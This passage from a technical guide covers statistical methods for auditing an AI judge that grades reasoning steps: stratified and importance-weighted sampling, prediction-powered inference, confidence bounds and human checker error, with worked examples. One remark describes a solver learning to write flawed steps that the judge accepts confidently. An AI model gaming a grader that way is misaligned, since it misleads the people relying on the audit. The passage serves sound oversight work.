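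Their recommendation is a safe default for step audits, but it will help less than it did in their experiments if only about 1% of the steps the judge accepts are wrong. With errors that rare, most of the possible gain and most of the risk come from unequal allocation.

### Learning the allocation from a pilot

An auditor can run a small pilot in every stratum and use the results, rather than the judge's confidence, to allocate the remaining checks. Choi and colleagues use pilots of ten labels per stratum. Because a pilot with no errors would give an estimated variance of zero, they add half an error and half a correct result to the counts before calculating it.

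Ten checks are too few to estimate a low error rate well. In the running example, where 1% of accepted steps are false acceptances, a pilot of ten accepted steps would find none 90% of the time, and the adjusted estimate would then be 4.5%. If a pilot of ten rejected steps also found one error, the formula would assign about 85% of the remaining checks to accepted steps, when the ideal share is 75%. For rare errors, an earlier audit of the same judge is a better guide than a tiny pilot.

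Reusing the pilot's results in the final estimate can also introduce bias. Suppose the auditor adds many checks to a stratum whose pilot had errors and few to one whose pilot had none. If the auditor then takes a simple average of all checks in each stratum, a pilot with too many errors by chance gets little weight because many later checks dilute it, while a pilot with too few keeps a large weight. This makes the estimated error rate too low on average. Choi and colleagues avoid the bias by counting the pilot's errors as a known part of the stratum's total and using only the later checks to estimate the errors among the remaining grades.

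Liu and colleagues measured how such choices affect confidence intervals. When they set the allocation from a pilot alone and averaged all the labels, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. A more moderate rule, which averaged the pilot-based allocation with one based on the judge's scores, gave better estimates than allocating by the scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

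Bias was only one cause of the low coverage. Even an unbiased way of combining the labels gave coverage of 85% to 93%, because the estimated standard errors were usually too small and occasionally far too large. An adaptive allocation can therefore estimate an error rate well without giving a reliable bound on it. An auditor who has to report a bound should fix the allocation in advance or use a method designed for adaptive sampling.

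### The TOME-Math audit

*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a stratified audit of an automatic proof grader. The grader judged models' solutions to 300 textbook exercises. The models had been trained on TOME-Math, a set of about 380,000 proof questions drawn from 2,118 textbooks. GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed each solution eight times, and the grader accepted it only if no review found a substantive error. This strict rule could easily reject sound proofs.

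The audit plan covers both kinds of mistake. Before looking at any human label, the team fixed the grader's prompts, its decision rule, the solutions and the sampling procedure. It then drew 600 solutions, 100 from each of six subjects, aiming for 25 per subject in each of four strata. The strata depend on how many of the eight reviews found no error: all eight, exactly seven, one to six, or none. Solutions with exactly seven have their own stratum because one adverse review decided the verdict. If a subject had fewer than 25 solutions in a stratum, the team took all of them and filled the remaining places from the nearest stratum.

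Mathematicians with doctorates or similar qualifications checked each solution against a reference proof, without knowing the grader's verdict or which model had written the solution. They could accept a different method of proof, and they ignored problems with style or notation. One annotator labelled all 600 solutions, and a second independently labelled 180 of them to measure agreement between annotators. A third settled disagreements, low-confidence labels and cases that an annotator could not judge.

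The team also recorded each solution's probability of selection so it could weight the results afterwards. According to the paper's table, the four strata differ greatly in size but received equal samples.

| Favourable reviews | Grader's verdict | Solutions checked | Share of all solutions | Share that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | Accept | 150 | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| 7 of 8 | Reject | 150 | 7.8% | 68.4% |
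| 1 to 6 of 8 | Reject | 150 | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| 0 of 8 | Reject | 150 | 31.8% | 2.8% |

On these figures, a solution with seven favourable reviews was over five times as likely to enter the sample as one with eight. The weights matter most for the share of rejected solutions that were sound. The plain average over the three rejected strata is (68.4 + 22.1 + 2.8)/3, or 31%. The weighted average is

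(7.8 × 68.4 + 18.1 × 22.1 + 31.8 × 2.8) / (7.8 + 18.1 + 31.8) = 17.7%,

close to the 18.1% that the paper gives. The plain average is much too high because solutions with seven favourable reviews make up a third of the checked rejections but only 14% of all rejections. Weighting also raises the agreement between people and the grader from 74.5% to 86%.

The figures are doubtful evidence about the grader. The table's caption describes how entries "should be reported", as a template for future results would, and the paper's text never discusses the numbers as findings. The numbers also conflict with one another. The table gives the grader's false-acceptance share as 8.7%, with a 95% interval of 6.3% to 11.5%. Only the 150 accepted solutions can contribute to this figure, and 8.7% of 150 is 13 errors, for which the exact interval is 4.7% to 14.4%. An interval as narrow as the published one would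 require about 450 accepted solutions. The same table's row for accepted solutions implies a different interval for the same quantity, 5.2% to 13.6%.

The share of accepted solutions, 42.3%, is also oddly high. The grader accepts only solutions with eight favourable reviews, so this share should equal the average pass rate over the pooled solutions. Yet only the paper's best model had a higher pass rate on the full test, at 43.9%, while the others ranged from 13% to 40%. The design is a good model for a step audit, and its table is a useful exercise in weighting, but the error rates need confirmation before anyone relies on them.

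The equal division of checks is also inefficient if the developer trains on accepted solutions. Three-quarters of the human effort went to rejected solutions, which add nothing to the estimate of the false-acceptance share. That division was reasonable for Fang and colleagues, who wanted to know whether their strict rule rejected too many sound proofs.

### Checking only doubtful grades

Human reviewers often see only the cases that a system flags as uncertain, and the error rate among those cases can differ greatly from the overall rate. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) compares two audits of an automatic scorer, one using a sample rich in difficult cases and the other using a sample balanced across models and prompts. Six language models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, and the scorer labelled the responses that made unsupported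 claims.

The scorer's precision is the share of responses it labelled as unsupported claims that the reference labels confirmed. For a prompt that neutrally asked the model to reconsider, precision was 0.667 on 81 hard cases and 0.958 (23 of 24) in the balanced sample. Over the full samples, which covered several prompts, it was 0.681 and 0.870. The hard cases therefore greatly understated the scorer's precision on ordinary ones. The reference labels came from another language model, not from people, and the small numbers leave wide margins of error, especially for the single prompt. Crayton recommends separate samples for finding failures and for estimating how often they occur.

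In the running example, using all 600 checks on doubtful acceptances would turn up about 30 false acceptances instead of 6, but would suggest an error rate of 5% when the true rate is 1%. Weighting can't correct this, because there are no checks of confident acceptances to weight. Choi and colleagues calculate the range of error rates consistent with the data when part of the population goes unchecked, by allowing the unknown error rate there to be anything from 0 to 100%. In this example, the false-acceptance share could be anywhere from 0.8% to 84%.

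Auditing only doubtful grades can also make the judge look more accurate than it is. If a solver learns to write flawed steps that the judge accepts with high confidence, checks of low-confidence steps will never find them. The auditor can still concentrate on doubtful grades, provided that every stratum receives some random checks and each result is properly weighted. The same applies when the auditor sets an audit probability for each step instead of each stratum.

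### One upper bound from several strata

A weighted average of several error fractions does not follow a binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson formula does not apply directly. Under proportional allocation, however, every checked step carries the same weight, so the auditor can add up the errors and use the ordinary formula. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956 that when the probability of an error varies between independent checks, an unusually low total is no more likely than if all the checks shared the average probability. The ordinary upper bound therefore remains valid, though it may be slightly high. If the auditor checks 500 confident and 100 doubtful acceptances and finds six errors, the upper bound is 1.96%, the same as for a simple random sample.

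Unequal allocation requires more work. Suppose the auditor checks 300 confident and 300 doubtful acceptances, and finds 1 error in the first group and 15 in the second. With weights of 5/6 and 1/6, the estimated false-acceptance share is 1.11%. Several methods give a 95% upper bound on that share.

| Method | Upper bound | Guaranteed to be too low in at most 5% of audits |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.7% | No |
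| Fisher's combination of tests | 2.5% | Yes |
| Separate 97.5% bounds, weighted and added | 2.9% | Yes |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 7.1% | Yes |

The normal approximation sets the upper bound at 1.645 standard errors above the estimate and has the same weakness as the Wald interval. If the true error rate among confident acceptances is 0.2%, a sample of 300 contains no errors 55% of the time. When that happens, the stratum adds nothing to the estimate or its standard error, even though it holds five-sixths of the population. With true rates of 0.2% in this stratum and 5% in the other, the bound is too low in about 14% of audits.

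The simplest guaranteed method is to calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper bound in each stratum at 2.5% risk, half the 5% allowed in total. The bounds are 1.84% for the confident acceptances and 8.11% for the doubtful ones, so their weighted sum is 5/6 × 1.84% + 1/6 × 8.11% = 2.9%. This sum is a valid 95% upper bound because the chance that at least one stratum's bound is too low is at most 5%. With *K* strata, each bound gets a risk of 5%/*K*.

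Adding the bounds gives a looser result than necessary because it assumes that both samples happened to contain unusually few errors. A tighter method tests the overall rate directly. For a candidate overall rate, say 2.7%, the auditor considers every pair of stratum rates that would average to it. For each pair, the auditor calculates the probability that each stratum's sample would contain as few errors as it did, then combines the two probabilities. The auditor rules out the candidate only if the combined probability is sufficiently low for every pair. The upper bound is the largest rate that isn't ruled out.

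*Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018) uses this approach to check reported election results against samples of paper ballots from different strata. It combines the probabilities *P*₁ and *P*₂ with Ronald Fisher's formula, −2(ln *P*₁ + ln *P*₂). For two independent strata, the auditor rules out a pair of rates when the result exceeds 9.49, the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, or equivalently when *P*₁ × *P*₂ is below 0.0087. In the example, at least one pair is not ruled out for every overall rate up to about 2.5%.

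*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) describes a related method by Spertus, Sridhar and Stark. Their baseline is the sum of separate bounds, which they consider needlessly conservative. Their method also tests every combination of stratum rates that gives the same overall rate, but it multiplies measures of evidence that remain valid as the sample grows.

Hoeffding's inequality, which is separate from his theorem on varying probabilities, limits the error of the weighted average without using the observed error rates. The one-sided margin is √(ln(1/α) × Σ(*W*ₕ²/*n*ₕ)/2), which is 6.0 percentage points here. Choi and colleagues show that proportional allocation minimizes this margin, but with 600 checks it would still be 5.0 points. That may be acceptable for a model with 80% accuracy, but it is too wide to be useful for a judge whose false-acceptance share is near 1%. *CleanScore* (2026),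 a method for auditing benchmarks, reports both a margin of this type and the narrower normal approximation, because only the former holds at any sample size.

All three guaranteed bounds in the table are higher than the 1.96% from a typical proportional sample, even though the unequal division gives a more precise estimate. When a stratum has few errors or none, its upper bound depends heavily on the number of checks. Moving 200 checks away from the confident acceptances therefore raises the bound on that stratum, which has five-sixths of the weight, however reliable the judge is there. With errors this rare, the auditor should use unequal allocation to estimate the false-acceptance share and proportional allocation to put a guaranteed bound on it.

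Strata can also tighten the bound if the developer does not need every accepted step. Suppose the developer decides in advance to withhold the 30,000 doubtful acceptances from training. All 600 checks can then go to the 150,000 confident acceptances, where the true error rate is 0.2% and a sample contains about one error on average. If the audit finds one error, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.79%, or about 1,200 flawed steps among those used in training.

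## Importance-weighted audits and help from automatic scores

A stratified audit gives every step in a stratum the same chance of a human check. An auditor with a confidence score for each step can instead set a separate audit probability for each one, as long as the weights in the final estimate account for those probabilities. Automatic scores can also help after sampling. If a second AI grader has marked all the steps, its verdicts can make an estimate based on a few hundred human verdicts more precise.

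### Weighting each check by the inverse of its audit probability

Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if accepted step *i* is flawed and 0 if it is sound, and let πᵢ be its audit probability. A computer makes a separate random draw for each step, and ξᵢ is 1 if the step goes to a human checker and 0 if not. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the number of false acceptances, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, is

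Σ ξᵢ*y*ᵢ/πᵢ.

A flawed step that had a 1 in 300 chance of a check therefore counts as 300 flawed steps. The proof that the estimate is right on average takes two lines:

E[ξᵢ] = πᵢ, so E[ξᵢ*y*ᵢ/πᵢ] = *y*ᵢ.

Adding up over all steps, E[Σ ξᵢ*y*ᵢ/πᵢ] = Σ *y*ᵢ, the true number of false acceptances.

As with strata, the scores behind the probabilities need not be accurate. The auditor must know every πᵢ, and each must be above zero, so it is best to record them before drawing the sample. Because each step has its own draw, the number of checks varies, and an audit planned for 600 will usually need between 550 and 650.

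### Which steps to check more often

Each flawed step adds 1/πᵢ − 1 to the variance of the estimate, and sound steps add nothing. With a uniform audit rate of 1 in 300, the 1,800 false acceptances in the running example add 299 each, or 538,200 in total. The standard error is the square root of this total, 734 steps, or 0.41% of the 180,000 accepted steps.

The auditor does not know which steps are flawed, but may have a rough probability *p*ᵢ for each. The expected variance is then Σ *p*ᵢ(1/πᵢ − 1). Minimising it for a fixed average number of checks, by the same calculation as for Neyman allocation, makes πᵢ proportional to √*p*ᵢ. If the auditor also subtracts the predicted value *p*ᵢ from each human verdict, the rule becomes

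πᵢ ∝ √(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)),

which is the standard deviation, or expected spread, of the human verdict. When errors are rare the two rules hardly differ. At *p*ᵢ = 1% the square roots are 0.100 and 0.0995.

Suppose the least confident tenth of the accepted steps contains 70% of the false acceptances. These 18,000 steps then include 1,260 flawed ones, a rate of 7%, and the other 162,000 include 540, a rate of 0.33%. The best split of 600 checks gives 198 to the least confident tenth and 402 to the rest, so the audit probabilities are 1.1% and 0.25%. Compared with uniform sampling, this split lowers the standard error of the estimated false-acceptance rate from 0.41 to 0.32 percentage points. About 360 checks divided this way would be as precise as 600 uniform ones, which is roughly 40% fewer checks.

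A typical audit with this split would find 14 flawed steps in the doubtful tenth, each counting as 91, and one elsewhere, counting as 403. The weighted total is 1,676, or 0.93% of accepted steps.

Because of the square root, a doubtful step here should have only about 4.4 times the chance of a check, even though it is 21 times as likely to be flawed as any other. If the auditor made the audit probability proportional to *p*ᵢ itself, every ratio *p*ᵢ/πᵢ would be the same, and their sum would equal that of a uniform audit. The doubtful tenth would receive 420 checks and the checkers would find about 30 flawed steps instead of 6, but the standard error would still be 0.41.

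As with unequal allocation between strata, the saving applies only to the estimate, not to a guaranteed bound. In the typical audit, the weighted sum of separate Clopper–Pearson bounds for the two groups is about 2.4%, higher than the 1.96% from a simple random sample with six errors.

### When one error counts as a thousand

Basing audit probabilities on the judge's confidence is dangerous when that confidence is misplaced. For example, a judge might be almost certain about 100,000 of the accepted steps, so the auditor checks each of them with probability 0.001. These steps receive about 100 checks and the remaining 80,000 receive 500, even though half of the 1,800 false acceptances are among the 100,000.

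If the checkers find six flawed steps in the doubtful group and none in the confident group, the estimate is 0.53%. One flawed step in the confident group would count as 1,000 flawed steps and raise the estimate to 1.09%. The standard error is 0.57 percentage points, so these 600 checks are only about as precise as 310 uniformly sampled ones.

The audit finds none of the confident errors 41% of the time, and the normal approximation is then as unreliable as it was for strata. With six errors in the doubtful group and none in the other group, the approximation gives a 95% upper bound of 0.89%, below the true rate of 1%.

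A floor on the audit probability limits the damage. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, mix the score-based probability with a uniform one:

πᵢ(mixed) = (1 − τ)πᵢ + τ*n*/*N*,

where *n* is the planned number of checks, *N* is the number of steps and τ is between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.5, no step has less than half the uniform audit rate. In the running example no error can then count as more than 600, and the standard error cannot be more than about 1.4 times that of a uniform audit, however bad the scores are. This protection is cheap. If the scores are as good as in the example with the doubtful tenth, mixing raises the standard error only from 0.32 to 0.33.

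Survey statisticians also use weight trimming, which caps the weights after sampling. With a cap of 300, the flawed step sampled with probability 0.001 counts as 300 instead of 1,000. The table compares these methods in the case of misplaced confidence. Its last column shows the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and random variation.

| Method | Largest weight | Average estimate | Standard error (points) | Total error (points) |
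|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based probabilities | 1,000 | 1% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| The same, weights trimmed at 300 | 300 | 0.65% | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| The same, mixed equally with a uniform rate | 462 | 1% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Uniform audit | 300 | 1% | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Trimming reduces the total error, but on average it removes 70% of the false acceptances in the confident group from the count. Because trimming can only lower the estimated number of errors, an audit meant to put an upper bound on the error rate could set that bound too low. The auditor cannot calculate how much the estimate falls, because that depends on the unknown number of false acceptances in the confident group. A floor set before sampling gives about the same total error here without any bias.

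Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use data to choose how to mix uniform and score-based sampling. Their method estimates how large the prediction errors are for different items, allows for mistakes in those estimates, and moves towards uniform sampling when the scores look unreliable. They prove that with consistent error estimates and a large enough sample, the best mixture is never worse than either uniform or score-based sampling. They recommend a geometric mixture, which multiplies powers of the two sampling probabilities and worked best on their survey data. Tuning the mixture requires examples of errors, and a pilot for a judge with a 1% error rate supplies very few, so a fixed half-and-half mixture is safer for a first audit.

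### Prediction-powered inference

So far the scores have only decided which steps people check. A second automatic grader can also contribute to the estimate itself. Let *f*ᵢ be 1 if the second grader considers accepted step *i* flawed and 0 if not. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines these verdicts with *n* randomly chosen human checks:

estimate = (average of *f*ᵢ over all *N* steps) + (average of *y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ over the *n* checked steps).

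The first term is the error rate according to the second grader. It has almost no random error, because that grader has checked every step, but it can be badly biased. The second term estimates that bias from the steps that have both verdicts.

In the running example, suppose the second grader flags 3,000 of the 180,000 accepted steps, of which 1,260 are flawed and 1,740 are sound. It catches 70% of the false acceptances and raises a false alarm on about 1% of sound steps. The first term is 3,000/180,000, or 1.67%. If 600 human checks find two flawed steps that the grader missed and six false alarms, the second term is (2 − 6)/600, or −0.67%, and the two terms add up to an estimate of 1%.

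Using this grader makes the estimate worse, raising the standard error from 0.41 points with human verdicts alone to 0.46. The auditor has to estimate the correction from the steps where the grader is wrong, and the batch contains 2,280 of those, more than the 1,800 flawed steps the auditor set out to count.

The remedy is to give the second grader less weight by multiplying every *f*ᵢ by a number λ in both terms. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the automatic score is biased. The best λ is close to the covariance of the two verdicts divided by the variance of *f*ᵢ. Here it is 0.42, which lowers the standard error to 0.34. The 600 checks then give the same precision as about 840 simple random ones.

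If ρ is the correlation between the human and automatic verdicts, the best λ multiplies the value of each human check by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). Here ρ² is 0.29, so the limit is 1.4. Kim expresses the same limit as a minimum sample size: to match the precision of *n*\* human ratings alone, a study needs at least *n*\*(1 − ρ²) human ratings, however many automatic ratings it has. With *n*\* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, the minimum is 60.

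A second grader that resembles the first helps much less. The false acceptances are flaws that the first grader has already missed, so a similar model may miss most of them too. If the second grader caught only 20% of them, with the same false alarms, the factor would be 1.03. A second grader's catch rate on ordinary flawed steps, such as those in a benchmark, can therefore be a poor guide to its value in an audit.

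The auditor should fix λ before the audit, preferably using earlier data. About six flawed steps are too few to estimate a covariance well, and Choi and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 showing that estimating such weights from few labels can add substantial uncertainty.

### Active statistical inference

In prediction-powered inference, people still check a uniform random sample, so many of their checks may go to steps that the second grader has already judged correctly. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) makes this criticism. Active statistical inference, the method that Zrnic and Candès propose, uses the automatic scores both to choose the steps and to improve the estimate. Its estimator is

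(1/*N*) Σ [*f*ᵢ + (ξᵢ/πᵢ)(*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)].

Statisticians call this the augmented inverse-probability estimator. Every step contributes its prediction *f*ᵢ, which may now be a probability instead of 0 or 1. An unchecked step has ξᵢ = 0, so it contributes only its prediction. For a checked step, the estimator adds the prediction's error, *y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ, weighted by 1/πᵢ to account for the errors on similar unchecked steps. Setting every *f*ᵢ to 0 gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, and using equal audit probabilities gives prediction-powered inference.

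As before, the estimator is unbiased because ξᵢ/πᵢ averages 1. Kim describes it as doubly robust, meaning it is valid if either the predictions or the sampling probabilities are correct. The auditor sets the sampling probabilities, so poor predictions can reduce precision but don't make the estimator invalid.

For a finished list of grades, the variance is

(1/*N*²) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)²(1/πᵢ − 1).

If the claim extends to future steps, the variance also includes the ordinary sampling variance of the whole batch. The best audit probability is proportional to the prediction's root-mean-square error, √E[(*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)²]. When *f*ᵢ is the true probability of a flaw, this is the standard deviation of the human verdict, as above.

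With the second grader from the example, 42% of the flagged steps and 0.31% of the others are flawed. If these rates are used as predictions, the best plan checks 79 of the 3,000 flagged steps and 521 of the rest. Its standard error is 0.25 points, which simple random sampling would need about 1,520 checks to match. Most of the improvement over prediction-powered inference comes from checking more flagged steps. A uniform sample of 600 would include only ten flagged steps, too few to estimate how many of the grader's flags are correct.

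That is the best case, because the auditor would need to know both rates in advance. Zrnic and Candès tested their method on opinion surveys, census records and protein data, and report that it can need over 80% fewer labels than classical methods. For yes-or-no labels, they measure a model's uncertainty as 2 min(*p*ᵢ, 1 − *p*ᵢ). When errors are rare, this is proportional to *p*ᵢ, and sampling in proportion to *p*ᵢ brings no gain on its own, but mixing in a uniform rate largely fixes this. In the example with the doubtful tenth, an equal mixture would give that tenth 240 checks and lower the standard error to 0.32, almost the best possible.

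Later tests were less favourable. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran the public code on one of the original surveys and changed only the mixing parameter. Purely uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the default equal mixture. On two more real datasets and a synthetic one, uniform sampling was about as good or better. They doubt that unreliable uncertainty scores fully explain these results.

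Li and colleagues examined a case closer to step grading, using GPT-4o's labels and stated confidence to study political bias, politeness and misinformation in text. Sampling directly by stated confidence often produced wide intervals, because overconfident scores gave some items tiny audit probabilities and therefore huge weights. Their robust mixture was almost never worse than uniform sampling and sometimes much better.

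Liu and colleagues start with proportional sampling within score strata. They suggest adding corrections or adaptive sampling only if these improve the result once the full cost of the evaluation is counted.

### Correcting a grader with known error rates

An older method from epidemiology treats the second grader as a screening test. Let *s* be the share of flawed steps it flags, *r* the share of sound steps it flags and *q* the share of all accepted steps it flags. If *p* is the false-acceptance share, then *q* = *sp* + *r*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

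*p* = (*q* − *r*)/(*s* − *r*).

In the running example, *q* is 1.67%, *s* is 70% and *r* is 0.98%, so *p* = 0.69/69.02, or 1%. An auditor who knew *s* and *r* exactly would need no further human checks. However, the estimate of *p* is very sensitive to *r* when flaws are rare. If the auditor believed *r* was 1.2%, the same calculation would give 0.68%.

People usually have to estimate *s* and *r*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both rates. In the example, using all 600 checks to estimate them would give a standard error of about 0.64 points, much worse than the 0.41 from ignoring the second grader. The correction uses the human verdicts only to estimate *s* and *r*, and discards their direct evidence about the share of flawed steps.

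Prediction-powered inference keeps that information, and in this example its standard error is 0.34 with the same checks. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches more generally in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and give conditions under which estimators of the prediction-powered type have strictly lower variance in large samples.

The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the human labels come from a different batch. Suppose an auditor has labelled steps from an earlier batch in which 5% of acceptances were flawed, and wants to use those labels for a batch in which 1% are. The correction still works if the second grader catches the same share of flawed steps and wrongly flags the same share of sound ones in both batches. Prediction-powered inference would be biased, because the average of *y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ changes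 with the share of flawed steps. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the true accuracy was 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the labelled data, and only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased throughout.

The assumption that only correctness affects the grader's verdicts may not hold for reasoning steps, because flaws in harder problems can be harder to detect. When other factors affect the verdicts, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the grader's error rates separately for different kinds of response.

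### How many human checks a second grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, study unbiased methods that combine a random sample of yes-or-no human grades with any number of automatic ones, without modelling how the verdicts depend on each item's content. They prove that no such method beats prediction-powered inference with the best λ. If the automatic judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² is at most one half, so the required number of human labels cannot fall by more than half.

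In a step audit, the counterpart of the evaluated model's accuracy is the share of accepted steps that are sound, which is 99% in the running example. A second grader that agrees with people on 99% of the accepted steps or fewer therefore cannot do better than double the value of a uniform human sample. The reason is a matter of counting:

- The grader's disagreements with people are the flaws it misses plus its false alarms.
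- The flawed steps are the flaws it misses plus the flaws it catches.
- If there are at least as many disagreements as flawed steps, there must be at least as many false alarms as catches.

At most half of the grader's flags are then correct, so ρ² cannot exceed one half even if the grader catches every flaw. The second grader in the example agrees with people on 98.7% of steps, so this limit applies. Its factor is 1.4, well below 2.

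High agreement alone does not make a grader useful, since a grader that accepted all 180,000 steps would also reach 99%. But Dorner and colleagues show that the limit for prediction-powered inference rises to 2/ε if the automatic judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the evaluated model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model would allow a factor of up to 4.

They also calculated the best possible factor on real benchmarks with models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it stayed below 2, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor, but it was still below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

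The theorem covers only uniform sampling, so the active plan in the running example can reach a factor of 2.5 with the same grader. The theorem's limit also may not apply to tasks where checking is much easier than solving. Grading a single step may sometimes be such a task, but an AI judge has already graded the steps in this audit, and the flawed ones among them are likely to be harder than average.

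Choi and colleagues tested how often an automatic judge would reduce the number of human labels needed. Eight models graded one another's answers, making 56 pairs on each of two benchmarks. Judge-assisted evaluation needed fewer human labels than direct checking for only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro and none on MMMU-Pro. The largest saving came from GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, where direct checking would have taken 1.45 times as many labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it as the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking.

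These results are optimistic about automatic verdicts because the comparison assumes that the auditor has an unlimited supply of them and can find the ideal numbers of correct and incorrect answers for calibration without extra work. They are also pessimistic because the comparison uses the Rogan–Gladen correction, and prediction-powered inference might still help for the other 50 pairs. In theory, prediction-powered inference with the best λ never does worse than human labels alone, although the gain may be negligible.

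Choi and colleagues also include the cost of the automatic verdicts. For the six successful pairs, using the judge saved money once a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55. Expert checks of difficult reasoning can easily cost more than that. If grading all 20,000 solutions in the running example a second time made 600 checks as informative as 840, each of the 240 checks saved would cost roughly $3 to $33 at the prices Wang and colleagues reported.

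Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, prove exactly when an imperfect judge helps to show that an error rate is below a target *t*. Their test estimates *s* and *r* from a small human sample, applies the judge to a large one, and sets a stricter threshold to allow for the uncertainty in both rates. For large samples, it is more likely than a test using only the human labels to certify a good system if and only if

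(*s* − *r*)² > [*t*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*p* + (1 − *t*)²*r*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)] / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

The left side measures how well the judge separates flawed from sound items. The right side measures the noise from estimating the judge's error rates, relative to the noise in a direct human estimate. A nearly perfect judge always meets the condition.

With a true false-acceptance share of 1% and a target of 2%, the second grader in the example clearly fails, since the left side is 0.48 and the right side is 1.80. A grader that caught 90% of the false acceptances would pass only if it flagged fewer than about 0.45% of sound steps. False alarms are the main obstacle because sound steps outnumber flawed ones by 99 to 1. The corresponding condition from Lee and colleagues is just as demanding, since a grader equally accurate on flawed and sound steps would have to be right about 99.04% of the time to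 beat human checks alone at this error rate.

Feng and colleagues tested their method on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers. It did better than direct human testing when the judge was good, but prediction-powered methods usually did even better. Feng and colleagues warn that the normal approximations behind their guarantee may lose precision when failures are rare. In a step audit, 600 checks would contain about six flawed steps for estimating *s*, so the stated 5% risk would be only approximate.

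In their experiments, a version of the test that knew the judge's true error rates outperformed every practical method, so reliable outside knowledge of those rates could be valuable. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* combines human labels and automatic verdicts with known limits on the judge's error rates, and reports more accurate estimates than prediction-powered inference. For a step audit, those limits would have to hold for the steps that the first judge accepted, and limits from a general benchmark might not hold there.

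## When the human checker is wrong

The methods so far treat the human verdict as the truth, but people overlook flaws and sometimes flag sound steps. The checker flags a share *s* of flawed steps (the catch rate) and a share *r* of sound steps (the false-alarm rate). As in the Rogan–Gladen correction for a second grader, the checker therefore flags a fraction *q* = *sp* + *r*(1 − *p*) of the accepted steps, where *p*, the false-acceptance share, is the fraction that are actually flawed. A bound calculated from the flags applies to *q*, which can be far above or below *p*.

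### How checker errors move the bound

Suppose 0.5% of accepted steps are flawed, and a checker catches 80% of flaws and wrongly flags 2% of sound steps. The checker then flags about 2.4% of accepted steps (0.8 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 99.5%), nearly five times the true share of flawed steps, and five of every six flags are false alarms. With this checker, even a judge that made no mistakes would pass the (299, 0) acceptance plan only 0.2% of the time.

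When a human checker misses flaws, the AI judge looks more accurate than it is. Suppose a checker raises no false alarms but catches only half of the flaws. If 2% of the steps the judge accepts are flawed, the checker will flag only 1% of accepted steps. If the checker flags nothing in a random sample of 299 accepted steps, the 95% upper bound on the share that are flawed is therefore about 2%, instead of the 1% it would be with a perfect checker.

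Only missed flaws can make an upper bound on *p* invalid. The term *r*(1 − *p*) is never negative, so *q* is at least *sp*, and *p* is at most *q*/*s*. Dividing the upper bound on *q* by the catch rate therefore gives a valid upper bound on *p*, whatever the false-alarm rate is. False alarms only loosen the bound, but they can loosen it a great deal. In the running example, where *p* is 1%, this checker would typically raise 17 flags in 600 checks, 12 of them false. The upper bound from 17 flags is 4.2%, and dividing by the catch rate raises it further.

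To estimate the false-acceptance share rather than bound it, the auditor can apply the Rogan–Gladen formula, treating the human checker as the imperfect test. Choi and colleagues show that this multiplies the sampling variance by 1/(*s* − *r*)², in addition to the variance that false alarms add. For this checker, the standard error of the estimate rises from 0.41 to 0.86 percentage points, so the 600 checks give about the same precision as 134 checks by a perfect checker.

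That calculation assumes the auditor knows both rates. If the auditor estimated the false-alarm rate from 500 steps known to be sound, uncertainty in that rate alone would contribute a standard error of 0.8 points, almost as large as the share being estimated. Choi and colleagues point out that a larger audit can't remove this error. Once an audit reaches a certain size, work on the checkers' reliability improves the result more than extra checks do.

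### How often experts disagree

Experts often disagree when looking for errors in difficult mathematics. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts and added up to two more until three gave the same answer. The table shows how often the first three experts all agreed on the solutions the team kept.

| Source of problems | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
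| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

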